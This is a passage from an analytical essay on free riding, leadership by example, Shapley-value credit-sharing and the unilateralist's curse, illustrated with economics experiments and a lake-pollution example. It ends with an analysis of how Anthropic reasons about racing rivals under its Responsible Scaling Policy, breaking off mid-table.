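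An influential argument for a negative m comes from Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*. In his model, each country compares the cost of cutting its own emissions with the benefit it gets from everyone's cuts. It keeps cutting until

B′(X) = C′(x).

Here X is the total of all the countries' cuts and x is the country's own. B′(X) is the value to the country of one more unit of cuts, and it falls as X grows. C′(x) is the country's cost of making that unit, and it rises with x. If one country cuts more than its own interest requires, perhaps because its citizens care about the rest of the world, further cuts become less valuable to everyone else. The other countries respond by dropping their most expensive cuts.

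In *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, Sturm and Weimann (2004) put numbers on the model for an experiment with five countries. Four of them each get a benefit of 500X − X²/2 and pay 3x², where X is the total cut and x is the country's own, so each cuts until 500 − X = 6x. The fifth benefits less from cuts. If all five follow their own interests, the fifth cuts 30 units and the others cut 47 each, for a total of 218. If the fifth cuts 40, the others cut 46 each and the total is 224. Each of the four cuts one unit less in response to the 10 extra units, so m is −0.1. Together they undo 4 of the 10, a leakage of 40%.

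In this example, free riding makes the extra cuts less effective, but they still leave the five countries better off overall. In the experiment's currency, the fifth country loses about 1,000, not counting any satisfaction its citizens get from a cleaner world, while the other four together gain about 7,800.

The risk is greater if the countries negotiate afterwards. Sturm and Weimann explain that Hoel also found that early cuts weaken the leading country's bargaining position, so the countries agree on smaller total cuts than if it had waited. Brandt (2003) reports in *Unilateral actions* that Hoel concluded an environmental group might be unwise to press its own government to cut emissions alone.

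In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) describes how investing in renewable energy can weaken a country's position in climate negotiations. A country that has already invested can limit its emissions cheaply, so it ends up with a smaller emission allowance than countries that have invested less, which find an agreement costly and hold out for better terms. If all countries expect this, they all invest less before the talks. A country can even gain by threatening to behave badly. Tirole describes a "brinkmanship effect", in which a region that would pollute more if the talks failed can demand better terms because the other region has more to lose.

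Harstad proposes a long-term agreement that sets allowances before countries make most of their investments. A single actor that expects serious talks soon may have a reason to offer a conditional commitment to restraint as part of a deal, instead of restraining itself beforehand. If no talks are likely, it has no bargaining position to protect.

### Leakage through markets

Other countries can also undo a cut without deciding to do less about pollution. If some countries restrict emissions, making steel there costs more, and some production may move elsewhere. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide a country's response to cuts abroad into a free-riding effect like Hoel's, a leakage effect of this kind, and an income effect. Changes in trade make countries richer or poorer, which changes how much they will pay for lower emissions. This income effect can work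 against the other two, so we can't tell from theory alone whether emissions elsewhere will rise.

In *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, Branger and Quirion (2014) collected 310 estimates from 25 studies of how large leakage would be. The estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. At the mean, if a group of countries cut emissions by 100 million tonnes, emissions elsewhere would rise by 14 million and the world total would fall by 86 million.

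These figures count against the claim that other countries will emit whatever one group saves. But they are forecasts from economic models, not measurements of what happened after a policy took effect. A model in which firms respond to prices but other governments' policies stay fixed would also leave out free riding and imitation by those governments. And the figures are for groups of countries. If a single steelworks closed while its competitors had spare capacity, they could replace far more than 14% of its output, just as rival farmers would replace most of the chickens that one farmer stopped raising.

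### People who give more when others do

Hoel assumed that the other countries are selfish, and he deliberately left open whether one country's action might lead others to behave similarly. Experiments suggest that many people respond this way. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but cost the contributor 0.6.

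Each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, a die roll then determined which member's table would count, so everyone had a reason to fill it in honestly. They played only once, so nobody could contribute in order to build a reputation.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, meaning that they gave more when others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less than the others did, which the researchers call a self-serving bias. Thirteen students, or about 30%, gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Six roughly matched the others' average contribution up to 10 tokens, but gave less and less as the average rose above that. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

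That bias matters when people interact repeatedly. If everyone gave 80% of what the others had given in the previous round, contributions that started at 10 tokens would fall to about 1 after ten rounds, even with no free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the usual decline in contributions to this kind of imperfect matching. Levati and Zultan, in *Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism*, let players contribute at any moment and recorded how many other contributions each player waited for before making another. They also found strong evidence of conditional cooperation, which remained stable even as total contributions declined.

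An actor can influence many people by example, but may have to keep contributing more than they do to stop the total from falling.

### Setting an example

Other experiments test this by having one member of the group contribute first, in view of the rest. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) combined the original data from 14 such studies, all of which chose the leaders at random. On average, people in groups without a leader contributed 38% of what they had, while those in groups with one contributed 51%. Leaders gave 60% and followers 48%. In the 11 studies that included both kinds of group, the gap was still about 11 percentage points after the researchers allowed for differences between the studies, and it lasted over time.

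For each extra token from the leader, each follower gave about 0.7 more. If the leader's example caused all of that, m would be 0.7, and in a group of four each extra token from the leader would raise the total by 3.1. With the payoffs of the Zurich experiment, the leader would lose 0.6 from her own token and gain 0.84 from the followers' tokens, for a net gain of 0.24. She would gain whenever each follower matched more than half of what she added. But leaders who have played several rounds also react to how their followers behaved earlier, so their influence is probably smaller than 0.7.

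Followers do better still, each gaining 0.54 on the same figures for every extra token the leader contributes. Eisenkopf and Kölpin confirm that leaders earn less than their followers, a result researchers call the leader's curse. In another review, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, Eichenseer (2023) found that followers contribute about 79% of what the leader does. Leaders were usually no worse off than an average player in a group without a leader, but few people were willing to lead. Leadership worked better when the group could also reward or punish members, and worse when the leader kept changing.

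The results are less encouraging in Sturm and Weimann's test of Hoel's model. They gave 120 economics students a lesson on the model, including what selfish players would do and which cuts would be best for everyone, and then had groups of five play it for ten rounds. In half of the groups, country 1 moved first. If everyone were selfish, it should have used this advantage to cut less than before, leaving the others to make up part of the difference. In 10 of these 12 groups, it instead tried to set a good example by cutting at or near the level that was best for the group.

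Three of those groups kept their cuts at that level until at least the second-last round. In seven, most followers took advantage of the leader and of anyone who followed it. Total cuts averaged 297 and 282 in the two versions with a leader, compared with 247 and 252 without one, but each version had only six groups, so the researchers couldn't rule out chance. Followers tended to cut more in groups where the leader cut more, the opposite of what Hoel's model predicts. Yet leaders earned no more than they would have if everyone had been selfish. Sturm and Weimann conclude that a country shouldn't put too much hope in its good example.

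Their conclusion is compatible with the more hopeful reviews, because an example can raise the average contribution while failing in most groups. A higher average is valuable if every contribution helps a little. But at the lake, where a single refusal wastes everyone else's filter, the actor should care more about how often the whole group follows.

### Organisers who had installed panels themselves

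A laboratory leader contributes money that benefits the followers, so they may be returning a favour. But an example can also provide information. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) examines a campaign for home solar panels that ran in Connecticut from 2012 to 2015. Each town had a volunteer organiser who encouraged residents to join, and about a third of the organisers installed panels through the programme themselves. The paper, which covers 58 towns, reports that these organisers recruited 62.8% more residents than the others.

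The organisers who installed panels may have been keener, or their towns may have had better installers. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that some organisers' roofs were unsuitable for panels. A roof's shape and shade shouldn't affect how hard its owner campaigns. The effect remained when the researchers used only the differences in installation that came from the roofs. Leafy towns might have both organisers and residents with shaded roofs, but the main result also held when the researchers allowed for the number of suitable homes in each town.

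They then ran survey experiments that described an organiser and asked people how likely they would be to install panels. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was about 5.1 if the organiser had installed them and 4.0 if he had not. In a second experiment, participants also read that they had overheard the organiser giving his true opinion of solar power. The average was 4.9 if he believed in it but hadn't installed panels, and 2.5 if he had installed them but privately thought they weren't worthwhile.

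People were responding mainly to what they thought the organiser believed, and his own panels were good evidence of that, because someone who expected to gain little from solar panels would be unlikely to pay for them. The idea comes from a theory of how beliefs spread, whose standard example is a person who eats a wild mushroom to show others that it is safe. These experiments measured intentions, not purchases. A third experiment found a smaller effect for four less common practices, such as replacing lawns and buying only second-hand goods.

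This suggests that when a factory at the lake installs a filter, it matters why its neighbours think it did so. Neighbours who think the factory believes the lake can recover may become more confident themselves, while those who think it wanted good publicity learn little about the lake.

### How many it takes to change a convention

People sometimes copy others because they want to do what everyone else is doing. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a minority has to be to change a convention. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the researchers formed ten groups of 20 people and paid them for agreeing on a linguistic norm. Once a group had agreed, the researchers' confederates tried to replace the norm. The researchers varied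 the confederates' share of the group and found that confederates who reached a critical mass consistently overturned the convention.

The researchers put that critical mass at about 25%. Their Atlas of Science article, *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, contrasts this with standard economic theory, which suggests that 51% of a group would have to start the change. A simple calculation shows how a minority can succeed. Suppose that in a large population, a committed minority always uses a new word, and everyone else uses whichever word most of their last three partners used. A few people will happen to meet two members of the minority and switch, which makes others more likely to switch. A committed minority of just over 11% is then enough to convert everyone. The threshold rises to about 17% if people go by their last five partners, and to more than half if they go by the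 whole population.

So 25% is not a general law, and Centola and colleagues themselves expect the critical mass to vary. According to a popular theory, pressure to conform creates these tipping points, but Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) point out in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* that it has been very hard to predict when a society will reach one.

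The result also depends on people gaining from doing what others do. Once enough people use a new word, anyone who keeps using the old one loses money. In the Zurich experiment, by contrast, a free rider keeps his advantage however many others contribute. At the lake, two of the five factories are 40% of the group, well above the supposed tipping point, but a third factory that expects only those two to filter should still treat water instead of filtering.

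### When others are likely to follow

Other actors can respond only to what they see. Carattini et al. (2022) ran Facebook advertisements for a scheme in which households share solar power. Interest rose by up to 30% when the advertisements mentioned "green reports" that would make a household's participation visible to others. But visibility also helps those who want to take advantage of the actor. A rival can move into a market sooner if it sees a competitor leaving, and a negotiator can demand more from a country whose investments are public. An actor should have some reason to expect imitation before it publicises its restraint.

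A leader's example is more convincing if it involves a sacrifice that somebody who didn't believe in the cause would be unwilling to make. But a greater sacrifice isn't always better. If installing a filter drives a factory out of business, its neighbours may well believe that the owner was sincere, but they will also conclude that filters are unaffordable. A leader also has to be able to keep contributing, since followers will usually give less than the leader does.

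Numbers matter too. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model, willing followers contribute only if they expect few enough free riders. When the leader contributes, the group has one fewer potential free rider, so a willing follower will tolerate a larger share of them among the remaining members. In a group of N people, that share rises by a factor of

(N − 1)/(N − 2).

This doubles it in a group of three and raises it by a third in a group of five, but by only 1% in a group of 101. The researchers add that a leader's contribution may make followers more optimistic about people in general, an effect that needn't shrink as the group grows. Their data provide little evidence about this because the groups had only three to six members.

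Group size is a more serious problem if everyone has to take part. Suppose 30% of actors are free riders, as in the Zurich experiment, and they are scattered at random. A leader with four followers has a 24% chance that none of them is a free rider, while a leader with ten has a chance of about 3%. A large group is also more likely to include a rival with enough spare capacity to fill any gap the leader leaves.

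The incentive to fill that gap varies. Fishermen can profit by catching whatever one of them leaves, and the other countries in Hoel's model save money by making fewer cuts. But no factory gains anything from a neighbour's filter until all five are running, so a leader at the lake may be able to win over public-spirited neighbours just by removing their doubts about each other.

### From students to firms and states

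Most of the people in the leadership experiments were students playing for small sums. They decided only for themselves, with no shareholders, voters or competitors to answer to. Sturm and Weimann say explicitly that their experiment doesn't allow them to give advice on environmental policy. Harstad thinks altruism and reciprocity are extremely important in daily life but often harder to observe in international policymaking. A government that wanted to match another country's sacrifice would still have to persuade its own parliament to pay for it.

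This suggests that the results about self-interest carry over to organisations better than those about reciprocity. A rival firm doesn't need any particular attitude to take a customer that another firm has turned away. Firms and states can still imitate each other for selfish reasons if they learn something useful from what others do.

Brandt applies this idea to states. If countries' costs are unrelated, a country that can cut emissions cheaply has a reason to hide this, because the others would expect it to do more and would do less themselves. But if costs are similar everywhere, a country that discovers that cutting is cheap wants the others to know. It may be able to prove this only by making a cut too large to be worthwhile for a country with high costs. The others then learn that their own costs are low as well, and they cut more. Brandt (2013) reaches a similar result for a country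 that knows that emissions do more damage than others think.

The signal makes m positive without anyone being generous. Its effect depends on how much the actors have in common. When a firm shows that a cleaner process is cheap, it gives competitors with similar factories a reason to adopt it, but not those whose equipment can't use it. Showing that restraint is possible but expensive may discourage everyone.

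Brandt also explains why those who go first are often disappointed. The country most likely to lead is the one that expects the strongest response from the others, so it has probably overestimated that response. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. An actor keener than its peers to set an example should therefore lower its estimate of their response before it acts. If a factory at the lake expects its filter to raise its neighbours' probability of filtering from 0.55 to 0.70, but the probability rises only to 0.60, the factory should have treated water instead.

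## How to judge one's own contribution

Before acting, an actor needs to estimate how much better the outcome would be if it chose one option rather than another. Afterwards, people want to divide the credit, the blame or the costs, which requires shares that add up to what actually happened. These two measures of contribution are different, and an actor that bases its choice on its share rather than on the difference it would make can easily choose badly.

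### Parfit's miners

Suppose floodwater is rising around a hundred miners in a shaft. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all hundred. Four people are ready to do this. A fifth could join them, or she could save ten other people elsewhere by herself.

Parfit uses this case against the view that each helper produces an equal share of the total benefit. If the fifth rescuer joins, her share is 20 lives, which is more than the ten she could save elsewhere. So on this view, she should join, even though the other four could save the same 100 people without her and the ten elsewhere will die if she does.

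We could repair the view for this case by subtracting from her share whatever her arrival takes from the others' shares. The other four would have saved 25 each without her and save 20 each with her, so her arrival reduces their shares by 20 in total and her net share is zero. The repair fails if there are only four possible rescuers, all four are needed, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. Her share of the miners is 25, so on this view she should leave, and 100 people die instead of 50. To fix this, we have to add to her share the 75 lives that her presence allows the other three to save. Each rescuer then counts as saving all 100, so we are no longer dividing the total into shares, only requiring each person to do whatever leads to the most lives being saved.

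The four rescuers' figures now add up to 400, although there were only a hundred miners. All four figures can be correct, because each compares what happened with what would have happened if one person alone had acted differently, but adding them together is a mistake. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate that a speaker wins by two judges' votes to one. He would have lost if he hadn't taken part, or if either of the judges who voted for him had voted the other way, so three people each made the whole difference.

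### Shares that add up

Charities, firms and governments often want figures for each party's contribution that they can add together. The usual method is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it by imagining that the parties join a project one at a time in a random order. A party's Shapley value is the average amount by which the total rises when that party joins, taken over all the possible orders.

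Let v(S) be what a group S can produce without anyone else, and let n be the number of parties. The Shapley value of party i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i together) − v(S)].

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is what i adds to S.

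*The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, lists the conditions that lead to this formula. The shares must add up to the whole. Parties that always add the same amount as each other must get equal shares, and a party that never adds anything must get nothing. If two projects are combined, each party's share must be the sum of its shares in the two. Only the Shapley value meets all these conditions.

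At the lake, a factory adds 30 if it is the last of the five to filter and nothing otherwise. It comes last in a fifth of the possible orders of joining, so its Shapley value is 6. After paying 3 for its filter it has 3 left, and the five together have 15, which matches the total benefit of 30 minus the 15 spent on filters. If either of two suppliers could have met a customer's whole need, whichever joins first adds everything and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

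| Case | Total | Difference made by each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five factories, all necessary | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Four rescuers, all necessary | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Five rescuers on the platform, four necessary | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Two suppliers, either sufficient | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The individual differences add up to far too much in the first two rows and to nothing in the last two. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so neither made a difference, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody deserves credit for calculus.

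### Should an actor choose by its share?

Sempere thinks people should also use Shapley values to decide what to do. He imagines that Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They could jointly fund a project worth 15, which needs both donations, or each fund a separate project worth 10. The separate projects are the better choice because they produce 20 in total. But each donor makes a difference of 15 in the joint project and only 10 in a separate one, so comparing those differences favors the joint project. If Alice and Bob compared Shapley values instead, they would choose the separate projects, because each donor's value is 7.5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one.

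This is a real danger, but judging by the difference made gives weaker support for the joint project than Sempere suggests. Alice makes a difference of 15 by funding the joint project only if Bob funds it too. If Bob is going to fund his own project instead, her donation to the joint one achieves nothing. They have the same problem as Whiff and Poof with their buttons, where there are two possible stable outcomes and one is better than the other.

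Once Bob has irrevocably paid for the joint project, Alice chooses between totals of 15 and 10. She should pay as well, but she won't if she compares her share of 7.5 with 10. In Sempere's larger example, twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them or each do something worth 10 alone. If all twenty are still choosing, they should work separately, for a total of 200. If nineteen are already committed and the twentieth compares her share of 5 with 10, she will give up a project worth 100 for one worth 10.

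The same thing can happen at the lake if its recovery is worth only 15. The recovery would then just cover the cost of five filters, while treating water would produce a surplus of 5, so the factories should all treat. But suppose four have mistakenly installed filters that they can't return. The fifth factory's share of the recovery would be 3, which would just cover the cost of its filter, so treating water appears better by 1. In fact, the total is 0 if it filters and −11 if it treats.

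Sempere offers an informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together achieve the most per dollar. Even if the proof works, it assumes that everybody does this. An actor facing partial compliance can't assume that, and has to treat the decisions others have already made as fixed. A defender of Shapley values could do the same by calculating shares only among people whose decisions are still open. If only one decision is open, the Shapley value equals the difference made, so the two sides would agree. If several are open, the people making them can compare the totals directly, as Alice and Bob can see that 20 is more than 15 without dividing either number into shares.

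Shares are more useful for judging costs. Suppose saving a life takes a charity, a researcher, a publicist and a donor, who each spend $5,000. Each can truthfully say that a life would have been lost without its $5,000. But if they all report that they save lives for $5,000, a reader will think $20,000 more would save four people, when it would save one. The Shapley value credits each party with saving a quarter of a life, which correctly implies a cost of $20,000 per life. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* recommends Shapley values as a protection against claiming too much credit for joint work.

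Partners who will work together again can also benefit from agreeing in advance how to share the credit, because this removes the advantage of paying last. If one funder always waits until the others have paid and then claims the whole result for its final contribution, the others will learn to wait too.

### The idle landlord

Shapley values measure what each party's participation adds, which isn't the same as what it deserves. In one of Shapley's examples, a landlord owns a field but does no work, and the peasants who work it own no land. If each extra peasant adds the same amount to the harvest, the landlord's Shapley value is half the harvest. This is because the peasants can produce nothing without his permission, so the formula counts that permission as a contribution. Similarly, a factory that held up the clean-up of a lake until the others paid it would get the same share as one that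 had campaigned for the clean-up for years.

The shares also depend on scarcity. In another of Shapley's examples, a pair of gloves is worth $1 and a single glove is worthless. If one person has a left glove and two people each have a right glove, the owner of the left glove gets two thirds of the dollar and the others get a sixth each. By the same arithmetic, a charity with one vacancy and two equally good applicants gets two thirds of the credit for the work, and each applicant gets a sixth, even though only one of them does the work.

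The Shapley value also depends on how we count the parties. If two of the five factories merge, there are four parties and each gets 7.5. The merged firm's two halves got 12 between them before, although the same five filters are running. Sempere finds a similar effect when he divides a government into the ten agencies that a vaccination campaign needs. An organisation that sends out reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten. Anyone who publishes a Shapley value should therefore say how they counted the parties.

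### When it would have happened anyway

Neither the difference a person makes nor their share of the total is always enough to judge their blame. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman makes a difference to whether he dies. Holding each responsible for half a death doesn't seem enough either. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act by itself harms nobody.

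He defines the set as the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the victim would not have been harmed. Suppose X gives a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully, and Y kills him painlessly first. If Y was going to kill him anyway, X and Y both belong to the set. But if Y acts only because the man is already dying and killing him is the only way to save someone else, X alone is to blame, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him.

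*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses Eggleston's objection that Parfit's test implies that merely taking part can matter morally, which Parfit had to deny in his argument against equal shares. The objection seems right if we use the test to choose what to do, since the unnecessary fifth rescuer would also be part of a group that saves a hundred miners. It is less damaging if we use the test only to decide whom to blame.

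The test can be used to examine the excuse that somebody else would have done it. Suppose two firms sell a dangerous chemical and either could supply the whole market. If a firm would have sold it whatever its rival did, the two firms did the harm together and the excuse fails. If the firm would have stopped had its rival stopped, it has a better excuse. But if the same is true of its rival, either firm could have ended the trade by visibly stopping first.

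### Five chances to be wrong

So far, the actor has known what its options would achieve. In practice it has to estimate this, and well-meaning actors can do harm just because several of them are making estimates. Suppose any one of the five factories could release a foreign fish into the lake to eat the weeds. The fish would in fact do damage, but each factory has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it would help. The chance that at least one factory releases it is

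1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

With ten factories, it is 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can take a step alone, and each relies on its own judgement of the common good, the group takes the step more often than it should, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Examples in an EA Forum entry include leaking information about weapons, a single country deciding to alter the climate, and introducing rabbits to Australia.

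If a step needs everybody, the most pessimistic member of the group decides whether it happens. If a clean-up needs a filter from each of five factories, and each factory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the clean-up a waste of money, a good plan has a 41% chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage actors from going ahead alone. The EA Forum entry lists three ways to avoid the curse: the members of a group can adopt a procedure for deciding together, discuss the step before anyone takes it, or defer to one another's views. To see how much this could help, suppose the fish is equally likely to be worth 10 or to do 10 of damage, and that each factory judges it correctly 90% of the time.

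| Rule | Chance that a good release happens | Chance that a bad one does | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any factory that favours it goes ahead | Over 99.9% | 41% | 3.0 |
| Any factory that favours it tosses a coin first | 95% | 23% | 3.6 |
| One named factory decides | 90% | 10% | 4.0 |
| A majority decides | 99% | 1% | 4.9 |

Voting works best here because the factories' errors are independent. If all five had read the same mistaken report, a majority would be wrong as often as any one of them.

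*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to all agents as such, because an actor can allow for it. A factory's decision to release the fish matters only if the other four hold back. If they act on their own judgement, their holding back means that all four think the fish is harmful. With four opinions against one, each 90% reliable, the chance that the fish would help is only 1 in 730, so the factory should hold back too. But if all five reason like this, nobody learns anything when the others hold back, and a good release never happens. If they can't talk, the best common policy is for each factory that favours the release to go ahead about half the time, which is why the table includes a coin. This is still worse than letting one factory decide, so they have good reason to talk.

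Other critics think the principle would do more harm than the curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support it. One reason may be that people reject good ideas more often than they accept bad ones, whereas the figures above assume the two errors are equally common. If each factory instead rejected half of all good releases, while still accepting 10% of bad ones, letting anyone go ahead would average 2.8 and majority voting about 2.5, because only one factory would have to recognise a good release.

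*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) suggests that people may already conform enough by instinct, so a deliberate policy of conformity would make them conform too much. This may be true of individuals in a crowd, but firms and states often benefit from moving first. The case for deferring is strongest when a step is irreversible and others could have taken it but chose not to, and an actor in that position should at least ask them why.

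### Forecasts that suit the forecaster

The curse affects people whose errors are honest and random, but errors also tend to favour the person making them. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the papers from a lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to predict what the judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Students playing the plaintiff predicted larger awards than those playing the defendant. When the pairs then tried to settle, 28% of those who had known their roles while reading the papers failed, compared with 6% of those who had read the same papers before learning their roles.

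People also adjust their beliefs about how badly others will behave. In *Conveniently Upset*, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) had one player divide tokens with another, who could accept a side payment that reduced the total for both of them. Dividers who could take more of the other player's tokens did so, and they were also more likely to predict that the other player would accept the side payment. The chance to take more apparently made it convenient to believe that the other player was corrupt.

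In a third experiment, people used their expectations about others as an excuse for doing what those others would supposedly have done anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech let people choose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and eight mice died if even one member chose the money. People in groups were more likely to choose the money, and the researchers attribute this mainly to participants' beliefs about whether their own choice would matter.

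These people weren't necessarily deceiving themselves. If each member of a group has a 40% chance of choosing the money, there is a 98% chance that somebody will, so a member who expects this is probably right. But if all the members choose the money for this reason, they make the forecast even more accurate. The first two experiments are better evidence of bias. A firm deciding whether to leave a profitable market has more to gain from a careful forecast than the participants in those experiments did, but it also has more to gain from a convenient one, and its managers may prefer employees who give them convenient forecasts.

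### Checking the estimate

An actor can write down its predictions, with probabilities and dates, before it decides. If it makes twenty predictions with 90% confidence, about eighteen should come true. If only twelve do, it has been overconfident, since an accurate forecaster making independent predictions would do that badly in fewer than one in 2,000 sets of twenty.

Claims about replacement are harder to check. A firm that accepts a contract on the grounds that its rival would have taken it never finds out whether the rival would have. It can learn more from the contracts that it or its competitors turned down. If it predicted that someone else would take those contracts, it can look up how often anyone did, how quickly, and whether the replacement behaved worse.

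Outside reviewers can help if they have nothing to gain from the answer. The lawsuit experiment suggests that they should read the evidence and make their own forecast before they learn which option the actor prefers. Reviewers from other organisations that could take the same step are especially useful, because asking them also guards against the unilateralist's curse. The actor can also argue against its own view. In a later version of the experiment, *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff told some pairs of students about the bias and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case. Of those pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

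Finally, the actor can state in advance what would make it stop. Suppose a factory at the lake has paid 1 to install its filter and must pay another 2 to run it, and that it could still switch to treating water for a surplus of 1. The money already spent makes no difference, so running the filter is worthwhile only if there is more than a 10% chance that all four neighbours will filter. But "we will stop if the chance falls below 10%" is a poor condition, because the managers who want to continue will be estimating the chance. A better condition is that the factory will stop if any neighbour refuses in writing or hasn't ordered a filter by the end of June. A firm that joins a harmful trade to reform it could likewise name the reforms it wants and the date it will leave if they haven't been made, and have somebody outside the firm decide whether they were made in time.

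## How AI developers have reasoned about rivals who will not slow down

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, considers AI development dangerous but entered the field in the hope of making it safer. Its founders left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and started Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic calls its strategy a bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should build some of the most capable systems rather than leave that work to people who care less.

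Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants Claude to think and behave, acknowledges that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic calls its circumstances non-ideal, but says it still takes full responsibility for what it does. It therefore defends its conduct as a best response to what others will do, rather than as what it would do in an ideal world.

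Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company run in this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. The fact that others will build AI anyway isn't enough to show this. Suppose three careless developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one would have a 2% chance. If the careful developer joins them and the others carry on as before, the overall chance of a catastrophe rises from about 27% to about 29%.

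| Who is at the frontier | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three careless developers | 27.1% |
| The careful one joins and nobody else changes | 28.6% |
| It joins, and each rival's risk falls to 9% | 26.2% |
| It joins, and each rival's risk rises to 11% | 30.9% |
| It stays out, and a fourth careless developer takes its place | 34.4% |

If the careful developer joins and nobody else changes, it adds to the total danger, even though it is much safer than the rest. The total stays the same only if its example or its research lowers each rival's risk to about 9.4%. It does more harm if the extra competition makes its rivals hurry. The case for joining is much stronger if a careless company would otherwise have taken its place, but that company might not have found the money or the staff. These numbers are invented, so to support its claim about the real world, Anthropic needs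 evidence about how it changes its rivals and about who would otherwise have taken its place.

### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

Since 2023 Anthropic has had a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic abandoned that approach in version 3.0, in February 2026, and now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk reliably low. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this distinction. Anthropic promises to promote the industry-wide recommendations by example, research and lobbying, but does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

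For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans differ little from what it recommends to all AI developers. If a model could help someone with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends. The difference is much larger for a model that could automate AI research, where the danger is greatest. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all its critical AI development, test Claude's behaviour systematically and publish the results. It writes that it can't unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

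Anthropic sees rivals who will not slow down as a collective action problem. It argues that the overall risk depends on several developers, so if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The one that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

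A factory that refuses to install a filter alone reasons in much the same way, but the comparison isn't exact. A lone filter certainly does nothing for the lake, whereas a lone pause stops one developer's work for a while. How much this helps depends on how much of that work its rivals replace. They would probably win some of its customers, but they would need time to turn the extra revenue into faster progress. The policy doesn't estimate how much they would replace, although the case against pausing alone depends on it.

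Anthropic makes it harder for itself to use the excuse that others are just as dangerous. If it decides that the risk across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must all approve the report. This is a sensible precaution against convenient forecasts, but all the approvers belong to Anthropic's own structure. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop Anthropic from going ahead.

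### Three conditional promises

In an appendix, Anthropic says what it will do in three situations involving its competitors. Two concern a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

| What Anthropic would have to know | What it promises |
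|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
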